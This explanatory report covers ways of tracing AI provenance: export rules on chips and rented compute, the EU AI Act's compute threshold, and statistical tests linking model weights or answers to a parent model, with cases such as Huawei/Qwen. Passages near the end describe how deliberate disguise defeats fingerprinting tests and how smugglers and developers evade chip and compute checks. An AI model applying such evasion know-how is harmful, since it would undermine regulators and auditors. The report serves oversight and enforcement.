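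The developer could let an outsider check the result without handing over the dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later proves that its answers to auditors' questions are correct. An auditor could ask how many 30-word runs the dataset shares with the novel. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an outside authority authenticates the datasets before training. A publisher could do this for an archive it licenses, but nobody can vouch for the whole web.

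Synthetic data, text written by another model, creates a longer gap in the record. Suppose a developer asks a competitor's model to write a million short stories and trains only on those. The developer's manifest, hash and proof may all be accurate. But if the competitor trained its model on the novel, some of the stories may borrow the novel's plot and characters, and the developer has no way to know which. The novel has then been commingled twice, once in each model's weights. Tests of descent might identify the competitor's model, but they would not show which books it was trained on. For that, the developer would also need the competitor's training records, just as a weaver needs the spinner's bale list. A company that sells access to its model through an API has little reason to share them.

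A model's knowledge of a plot also doesn't show that anyone copied the book. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a work can influence other texts in the training data, so a model may learn about a novel from reviews and summaries. The French bill leaves open whether this counts as use. A legislature could settle the question by defining use as training on files that contain a passage of a certain length from the work. A developer with a committed dataset could then rebut the presumption by searching it for such passages, but the rule would not help an author whose story had reached the model through synthetic data.

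## Can chips and training compute be traced?

Suppose a developer says it trained a model on chips rented in Norway, using fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Tracing the chips is somewhat like tracing cotton, because companies make, ship and rent them. The computation leaves behind only records, including electricity bills. American export rules contain a presumption about chips, and the EU's AI Act contains one about computation.

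### The foundry rule

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Making such a chip usually involves several companies. A designer plans the circuits, a fabricator (or foundry) such as Taiwan's TSMC makes them on pieces of silicon called dies, and a packager mounts one or more dies in a case, sometimes with memory.

The fabricator may not know how powerful the finished chip will be. According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC relied on the word of Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. American rules barred Huawei from buying them. The fraud came to light in October 2024, when researchers at the firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's AI processors.

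The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with a presumption in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule presumes that a logic chip is a restricted chip for data centres if a fabricator makes it on the "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced one, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. A fabricator or packager that cannot overcome the presumption has to follow the rules for restricted chips, which generally means applying for a licence. This is milder than the UFLPA, under which CBP refuses the goods.

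BIS chose this trigger because a fabricator always knows its own process but may not know much else. Contracts can forbid it to study a customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance. An earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory, was easy to avoid because a customer could order dies just below the limit and have another company package them into something more powerful.

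But the same processes also produce chips for phones, cars and network equipment, so the trigger applies to many products it isn't meant to cover. The rule therefore depends on easy ways to rebut the presumption.

### Three ways to rebut the presumption

- **The designer is approved or authorised.** BIS and other agencies vet approved designers, and the first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no base or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and agree to supply information for the fabricator's reports. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, explains that the designer must also attest that the chip's performance is below the restricted level. An approved designer's powerful AI chips therefore still need licences wherever the rules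 require them.
- **The fabricator packages the chip itself**, outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a set limit.
- **An approved packager does the packaging** and attests to the same thing. The first list had 24 companies, including Samsung, Intel and TSMC.

The limits in the last two routes rise over time, but only for packages without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data quickly to AI processors.

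| Year of export | Limit with high-bandwidth memory | Limit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028, when the 35 billion limit presumably continues. The fabricator estimates the number of transistors in each die by multiplying the die's area by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the estimates for all the dies in the package.

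CBP gives little weight to a mill manager's affidavit, yet BIS accepts a signed statement. The difference is partly that only a few companies can make these chips, and they handle the product themselves and have a lot to lose. According to the House committee, TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo orders. But a fabricator also earns money from the orders it attests to, so the arrangement works only if the penalty for a false attestation is large and likely.

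Fabricators also have to report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorised designers, but not on those they make for approved designers. Each report lists the designer, its products and the quantities sold, and includes a vetting form. The form covers, for example, whether the final destination is a freight company or whether someone seems to be paying too much. If the fabricator cannot resolve a suspicious answer, it has to investigate before going ahead.

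### One chip under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a chip for network switches. The start-up is not on the approved list, and Malaysia is not one of the countries whose designers can be authorised. A Taiwanese fabricator makes the 170-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

- One die: 170 × 100 million = 17 billion transistors.
- Two dies in one package: 34 billion.

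Under the original rule, the single-die version overcomes the presumption if the fabricator or an approved packager does the packaging and signs. In 2026 the two-die version does not, because its 34 billion transistors exceed the limit of 30 billion. In 2027 it would pass only if it had no high-bandwidth memory. If it failed, a datasheet from the start-up showing that the chip is useless for AI would not be enough, because a datasheet counts only if the designer is approved or authorised. The fabricator would have to apply for a licence.

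So transistor counts can flag the wrong chips. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion transistors. Apple avoids the problem because it is an approved designer, but a small company with a similar product would not have that protection.

Industry has raised broader objections. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained in part of its comment on the rule that other governments were negotiating better market access for their companies while the United States had negotiated none. That is a reason to worry about the combined burden on American firms, but not evidence that the presumption applies to the wrong chips. South Korea's complaint is more specific and concerns a change BIS made in November 2026.

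### What changed in 2026

The rule is still in force but has been amended. Under the original version, designers would lose authorised status after 13 April 2026 unless they had applied for approval, and those that applied would keep it for only 180 days. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give designers more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications.

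Its legal basis was also in doubt. The worldwide licence requirement behind the presumption first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate measure that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that fabricators might conclude the foundry rule had lapsed too. He believed TSMC and others were still following it, and asked BIS to say clearly that it applied.

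BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and keeps the foundry presumption but makes it harder to rebut. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

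The Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that attestations by fabricators and packagers no longer help a designer if it or its ultimate parent is based in one of those five countries or in a country of concern such as China or Russia. Only the designer route remains, so the Malaysian start-up's 17-billion-transistor chip, which passed in October, now needs BIS to approve the start-up or grant a licence.

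The change targets Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that split a design into dies small enough to pass. However, small designers without approved status were the main users of the attestation routes, and the Korean report predicts that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers will suffer. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. BIS has in effect decided that a designer's location is a better guide to deception than a transistor count. That may be true of front companies, but nobody has published figures on how many of the affected designers are genuine.

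### Resale and smuggling

The foundry rule applies before anyone has used the chip. Afterwards, the chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and several owners.

In the largest criminal case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the scheme's start to around October 2023. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice.

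EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds similar methods across several prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, transit points in South-East Asia, and relabelled goods. A first-sale record is of little use against these methods because Nvidia's invoice may correctly name a server maker, and the server maker's invoice a customer in Malaysia, even when the servers are in Shenzhen.

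Some transfers don't involve smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced chips, and that some then leased or sold them to companies in South-East Asia. The November rule's exemption for American companies depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but a company with headquarters in California can have owners in Shanghai. BIS does expect exporters and data centres to investigate direct or indirect Chinese ownership, but they then face the problem of tracing shareholders.

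### Rented chips

A Chinese developer may not need to possess any chips, because it can rent them in another country and send its work over the internet. For years, the export rules did not cover this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

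The November rule narrows the gap by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

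Data centres that already provided this much to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, and that the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, a choice much like the one facing a cotton mill that wants to sell to the United States.

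The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. The same chips can also train language models, so to use the exemption honestly, an operator has to know what its customer is computing, which its ordinary records don't show.

The records are more useful to an honest developer. A developer that says it rented its chips in Norway can produce a contract, monthly bills and the data centre's usage logs, and an auditor can ask the data centre to confirm them. These records only link the developer to the chips. To link the chips to a particular model, the developer would also need training logs or one of the cryptographic training records that researchers are developing.

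### Checking where a chip is

A location check would reveal whether chips sold to a customer in Malaysia had stayed there. The most discussed version among engineers relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply four milliseconds after sending the number, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near Singapore to fake the result.

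The method cannot show who is using the chip, so it would not detect an illegal rental. A chip that never replies may be in China, broken, or in a secure facility with no internet connection.

No American law required such checks in late 2026, but the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported on 13 November that the act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill. SIA had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests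 to confirm the remark.

Even if the bill passes, it may not lead to signal-based location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and gives the department up to a year after enactment to require one. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. An inspection in one of the smuggling cases involved 2,107 servers, which suggests how many machines an auditor might have to examine.

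### The EU's presumption about computation

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model then counts as posing a systemic risk, and its provider must test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

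A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks. The provider has to substantiate this argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model keeps its classification. For example, a provider might concede that it used 2 × 10²⁵ operations but show that its model predicts protein structures poorly and can do little else.

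A provider can also deny that the presumption applies by saying that it used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The two defences resemble the exception review and the applicability review in customs law. But a customs officer can detain shirts because of a suspicion about their cotton, while an AI developer counts its own operations and doesn't notify anyone if the total is below the threshold. The Commission can request documents and can designate a smaller model on its own initiative, but it first needs a reason to investigate.

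### Estimating the computation

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are what it processes in training. For each token, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

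For a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 63% of the EU threshold. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes:

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours

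Ten thousand chips could finish the training run in 18 days. The 760 chips allowed under the American cloud threshold would need about eight months, and more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for these the formula should count only the weights used. The Act also counts other work that improves a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If the developer had a model with 400 billion parameters write one trillion of the training tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 8 × 10²³ operations and bring the total to 7.1 × 10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. Adding 30% would not take this model over the threshold, but it would take one declared at 9 × 10²⁴ over it.

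### Checking a declared figure

Suppose the developer declares 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations but trained the model on 24 trillion tokens, which takes just over 10²⁵. Anyone can count the parameters if the model's weights are public, but nobody outside the company can count the training tokens.

The cloud bill would show about 7 million chip-hours instead of 4.4 million. That is suspicious, but the developer could say that it spent the other 2.6 million hours on experiments and failed runs, or that its software ran the chips at only 25% of their theoretical speed instead of 40%. Both are common, so the bill alone wouldn't prove that the training run was longer.

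A bill is better for setting an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have done. If a chip can't exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second, performing 10²⁵ operations takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, so a developer that used fewer could not have crossed the threshold. If the developer used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, the minimum falls to 1.4 million chip-hours. A developer billed for 4.4 million chip-hours therefore can't prove from the bill alone that it stayed below the threshold, even if it did.

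| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | Chip-hours rented, and so the most computation they could have performed | What the chips computed, or use of other providers |
| Electricity meter | Energy used by the whole site | How much of it went into training |
| Chip inventory | The most a site could compute in a given time | Whether the chips were busy |
| Developer's training log | Tokens, parameters and number format | Whether the log is true |

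Electricity use is the roughest check. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the declared run would use about 6 gigawatt-hours. A site that used only 1 gigawatt-hour could not have hosted the run, but a site that used 50 might have spent most of that energy answering customers' questions. A chip inventory is a similarly rough check, since 10,000 chips could complete 20 such runs in a year.

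The records are more useful together. If the log, the bill and the meter all show the same dates and number of chips, a developer hiding nine trillion tokens would have to falsify its log and invent experiments to fill the extra hours, and an auditor could ask for the results. A developer that split its training between its own machines and two cloud companies would be harder to catch, because each cloud company would see only its own share. A spinning mill's customers have the same difficulty when the mill shows each of them the same bale list.

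## Can model weights be traced to an earlier model?

Model weights can usually be traced to an earlier model they were built from, though not to the chips used to train them. Fine-tuning preserves much of the structure of the original weights, so if a company presents a fine-tuned version of somebody else's model as its own, anyone with both sets of weights can test for the resemblance. The tests are weaker when the tester has less access to the models, and they fail almost completely when the company trained its model on the other model's answers instead of copying its weights.

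### Why a copy resembles its parent

Before training, software fills a model with random weights. Each layer contains thousands of units, each of which combines several inputs into one number. These units have no natural order, so if an engineer swapped two in the same layer along with all their connections, the model would give exactly the same answers. Which unit develops which function therefore depends on the random starting weights, and two companies that train the same design on the same data will end up with their units arranged differently.

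Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's arrangement of weights, and nothing in the process pushes the weights out of it. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain this mathematically in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Training follows the slope of the model's error, which is zero in any direction where a change would not affect the model's answers. In those directions, the weights therefore stay where they were randomly initialised. The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, which the popular training method AdamW does not quite meet, but in practice the traces have survived trillions of tokens of further training.

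### With both sets of weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. They calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing at least as much similarity as they observed if the null hypothesis is true.

One test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model was copied from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the pairing between unrelated models is random. Even with only ten units, a random pairing would match all ten in order only once in 10!, or about 3.6 million, tries. Real layers have many more units, so even an imperfect match can be very strong evidence that the models are related.

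The researchers compared the weights of 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, testing each of the 210 pairs for shared ancestry. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, over a third of the parent's own training. The researchers also trained two models with the same design and data but different random starts, and the test did not flag them as related. Comparing the models' answers was much less reliable. By that measure, Llama 2 was further from its descendant CodeLlama than from some unrelated models.

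The p-value is valid whatever the suspect model's developer did, as long as the accuser trained its own model in an ordinary way. The accuser therefore does not have to trust anything the accused says.

Zhang and Goldstein's test can compare models of different sizes and designs. It looks first at the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. Software finds the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's, and gives a score *c* for how closely that rotation resembles a simple reordering of the *n* columns. Identical models score *n*. Unrelated ones score much lower, though still above zero, because the software picks whichever ordering fits best. Approximately,

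ln *p* ≤ ln(*n*!) − *c*²/2

The first term corrects for the *n*! orderings the software could have chosen. In one experiment, a model that inherited most of its weights from a parent with 896 columns, but had learned a new vocabulary, scored 325.9.

- ln(896!) ≈ 5,199
- 325.9² ÷ 2 ≈ 53,105
- ln *p* ≈ −47,906, so *p* is about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶

A score of 90 would have proved nothing, because 90² ÷ 2 is only 4,050 and the correction would have outweighed it.

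With numbers this extreme, an error is far more likely to come from a tester downloading the wrong file than from coincidence. The two models may also share an ancestor that both companies were free to use. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can show that two models are related but cannot reconstruct their lineage, so it does not reveal which came first. To establish the order, an examiner needs release dates or a hash that one developer published before the other model existed.

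Some comparisons of weights are less well founded. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser who chooses the inputs to one older fingerprinting method can make an unrelated model look like a copy. The accused should therefore be able to repeat the test with inputs that neither side picked. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights without any inputs, so an accuser has none to choose. But it covers only 29 pairs of models and does not establish how often unrelated models would match by chance in a large registry.

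Weight comparisons help an innocent developer more than tests of training data do, because a negative result on a training-data test is only weak evidence of innocence. A good weight comparison almost always detects an ordinary fine-tuned copy, so a developer accused of copying one named model can defend itself by letting an examiner compare the two models' weights, without publishing its own.

### With the parent's training order

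If the suspect model is available only through an API, the accuser can look for weaker evidence. Models memorize passages seen late in training slightly better than those seen early, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this bias. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) base a test on it in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They named the test after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing still shows.

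The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the parent's training run. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model can favour the parent's later passages only by luck. The tester asks how probable the suspect finds each passage and compares those scores with the training order. Here is a toy version with five passages, where rank 5 is the passage the suspect finds most probable:

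| Position in the parent's training | Rank of the suspect's score | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*m*(*m*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8

Here *m* is the number of passages. A correlation of 0.8 over five passages has a p-value of about 0.07, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation at least that high. Real correlations are far weaker, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester uses many more passages. A correlation of 0.01 is only one standard deviation from zero over 10,000 passages, but ten standard deviations from zero over a million.

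Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers have published their training data in order. The models had 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

The test also caught a mistake in public documentation. A version of Pythia that researchers often use to study training was documented as trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its memorization pattern matched the order of the data in the version that still had duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The developers had apparently mislabelled the model by accident, which would still have misled a buyer who relied on the label.

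Few commercial developers will publish the order of their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. An examiner would also need to know that the order is genuine, because an accuser who wrote the list after querying the suspect model could arrange it to match the results. Publishing a hash of the list before the suspect model's release would rule that out.

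The same idea can work when the accuser has only text that the suspect produced, but it requires either a lot of text or partial retraining of the parent model. Counting phrases that the text shares with early and late training data took at least several hundred thousand tokens. The other method repeats the end of the parent's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. For a model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.0014, though the results varied widely because there were only two retrained versions for comparison.

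### With nothing but the answers

Often the accuser can only put questions to the suspected model. In a 2024 dispute mentioned by Zhang and Goldstein, critics suspected that Llama3-V was a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM. They asked it to read rare characters from ancient oracle bones, which MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to recognise. Few models have such an unusual skill, so researchers look for mistakes that are distinctive to a model instead.

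*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by looking for shared mistakes, much as scholars use shared variants to work out which manuscript was copied from which. The method selects 40 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 3,000, choosing ones that the parent model answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. It excludes correct answers because any good model might give them. The tester then puts each question to the suspected descendant with the options in four different orders and counts how often it makes the parent's choice. In one illustration, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B matched 39 of its parent's 40 choices. An unrelated Qwen model matched 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

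The researchers tested Stemma on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs from 56 public models. With the threshold set to allow false positives in 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, or about 86, and wrongly matched about six unrelated pairs.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, instead search for odd strings of text after which the parent model gives one word only a slightly higher probability than another. An unrelated model is about equally likely to rank either word higher. They use around 300 such prompts and set the threshold for a match by measuring how often unrelated models agree with the parent. In tests on nearly 700 variants of five models, using only the models' text output, the method identified between 81% and 98% of true descendants, depending on the model and how developers had altered it. At most 1.5%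 of unrelated models matched. The descendants it missed had usually become much worse at ordinary tasks.

On Stemma's benchmark, however, Hu and colleagues' method found only 7% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. The benchmark often compared a parent that received plain text with suspects that received the same text inside a chat format, which can change a model's answers. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 82% of related pairs and Stemma found 90%. Published accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy in a particular case, and an accuser should have to show the method's error rate on models deployed the same way as the suspect.

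Deliberate disguise weakens all these tests. The exact p-values for weights assume that nobody rearranged the copy to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that is harder to fool, but its p-values have no mathematical guarantee. Hu and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the exact prompts could escape detection completely, while one who knew only the general idea nearly always failed. Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against a developer trying to evade it, and they warn against using its score as the sole basis for enforcement. A match is still good evidence, but a failure to match should not clear a company that had the skill and motive to hide a copy.

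### A thousand candidates

Suppose a website hosts 1,000 models, and its owner wants to know whether a new one derives from any of them. None is in fact related. If the owner tests each candidate and reports every p-value below 0.01, the expected number of false matches is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

If the tests are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance that none of the 1,000 tests produces one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An innocent developer is therefore almost certain to face an accusation.

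The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The owner would report only p-values below 0.00001, which keeps the chance of any false match to at most 1%. Good weight comparisons still pass easily, since a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ is negligible even when multiplied by a thousand. Tests based on models' answers are less reliable here. If one of the 1,000 candidates is the parent, a test with Stemma's error rates will probably find it but will also flag about ten others, so any one match has only about an 8% chance of being right. If an investigator already had reason to think there was a 50% chance that a particular model was the parent, a match would raise that to about 99%. These tests are therefore much better at confirming a specific suspicion than at searching through many candidates.

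*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) deals with the problem by adding models known to be unrelated as controls. The tester first finds the most similar of all the models and stops if it is a control. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* also tests the candidates as a group. If the closest candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest, the procedure sets it aside as a possible ancestor and repeats the test on the remaining candidates until none stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the final set of possible ancestors contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

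The method mainly guarantees that it will seldom leave out a true ancestor. An accused company cares more about the opposite error, in which the method names a model that is not an ancestor. For this the researchers offer a "non-infringement score", the p-value for the hypothesis that no candidate stands out. It averaged more than 0.85 for models with no ancestor in the pool and nearly zero for the others. A company could use a high score to answer an accusation about well-known public models, but not one about a private model that was never in the pool.

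### Distillation

A student model need not share any of its teacher's weights, so Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and Goldstein both count a student that started from its own random weights as unrelated to its teacher. This distinction is easy to miss because many models get their starting weights from one model and learn from the answers of another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models in Hu and colleagues' experiments, learned from the answers of DeepSeek's R1 but started from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Comparing weights would trace it to Alibaba but not to DeepSeek.

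Distillation affects a model's behaviour. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the first token of each answer from 13 models with the first token from DeepSeek-V3. One Llama-based student of DeepSeek had an agreement score 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a comparable model built on the same base. But the researchers could isolate that difference only because they knew which base the student had started from. Across the whole group, agreement depended mostly on whether models were trained on data from the same laboratory. Even among models that share weights, the method sometimes identified a sibling model as the parent.

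Models can sound alike for innocent reasons, too. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A developer may also pick up a competitor's answers from web pages where users have posted them. Similar answers alone are therefore weak evidence of distillation. The teacher model's owner may have better evidence in its records of who queried the model.

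### Huawei and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei presented Pangu Pro MoE as its own work. The group alleged that Huawei used upcycling, in which a developer expands an ordinary model into a larger one that uses only some of its weights for each token. Both models were public, so the group didn't need Huawei's cooperation to compare them.

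In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights were spread in each layer's four attention matrices, which relate the words in a text to one another. This gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. The correlations between the Pangu and Qwen curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also showed that the curves persisted through a documented case of upcycling, and found similar patterns in other parts of Pangu and Qwen.

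Two smooth curves can correlate for reasons unrelated to ancestry, as the scores of 0.3 to 0.7 for the other pairs suggest. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated ones would reach 0.9. But Zhang and Goldstein later ran this method on a public benchmark, where it found 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. The benchmark included few models that developers had enlarged or cut down, so it was not quite the right test. The evidence is not conclusive, but it would justify asking Huawei for its earliest saved weights and its training logs.

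Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training Pangu on top of another company's model and said it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. No court heard the dispute, so no judge could assign a burden of proof or order Huawei to produce its logs. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin. Even proof that Pangu was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B would not have shown infringement, because Alibaba had released that model under a licence that allows reuse with attribution. The accusation was mainly that Huawei had misdescribed its work.

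### "From scratch" in South Korea

South Korea's government held a competition to develop national AI models and expected teams to build their own instead of adapting foreign ones. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited the high cosine similarity between the two models' layer normalisation weights, a small subset of each model's weights.

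Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is misleading when all the numbers are positive and close to one another, as these weights tend to be. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which could be mistaken for proof of copying, but the second list is lowest where the first is highest, and their correlation is about −0.65. Ko needed to compare the reported figure with scores for unrelated models, many of which would have been just as high.

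Upstage held a public session the next day, without waiting for anyone to decide who had the burden of proof, and showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model. Ko then apologised for not having checked his claim more carefully. Upstage could respond so quickly because it had kept those records. A company that had deleted them would have had to argue about statistics.

Critics found that the model from Naver, another competitor, used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, with weights from Qwen. Naver acknowledged this but argued that the encoder was a standard component and that it had developed the core of the model itself. The dispute was then about what "from scratch" meant. The science ministry decided that teams could use open designs but had to start with fresh weights and do their own training, and on 15 January it eliminated Naver. A rule about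 model provenance would have to specify in advance whether one borrowed part counts, as the UFLPA does with the words "wholly or in part".

### Accusations of distillation

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was distilling American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, details of the requests and other technical signs.

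That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious on its own. The pattern is visible only across all the accounts. Anthropic could see them all, but outsiders had to rely on its summary.

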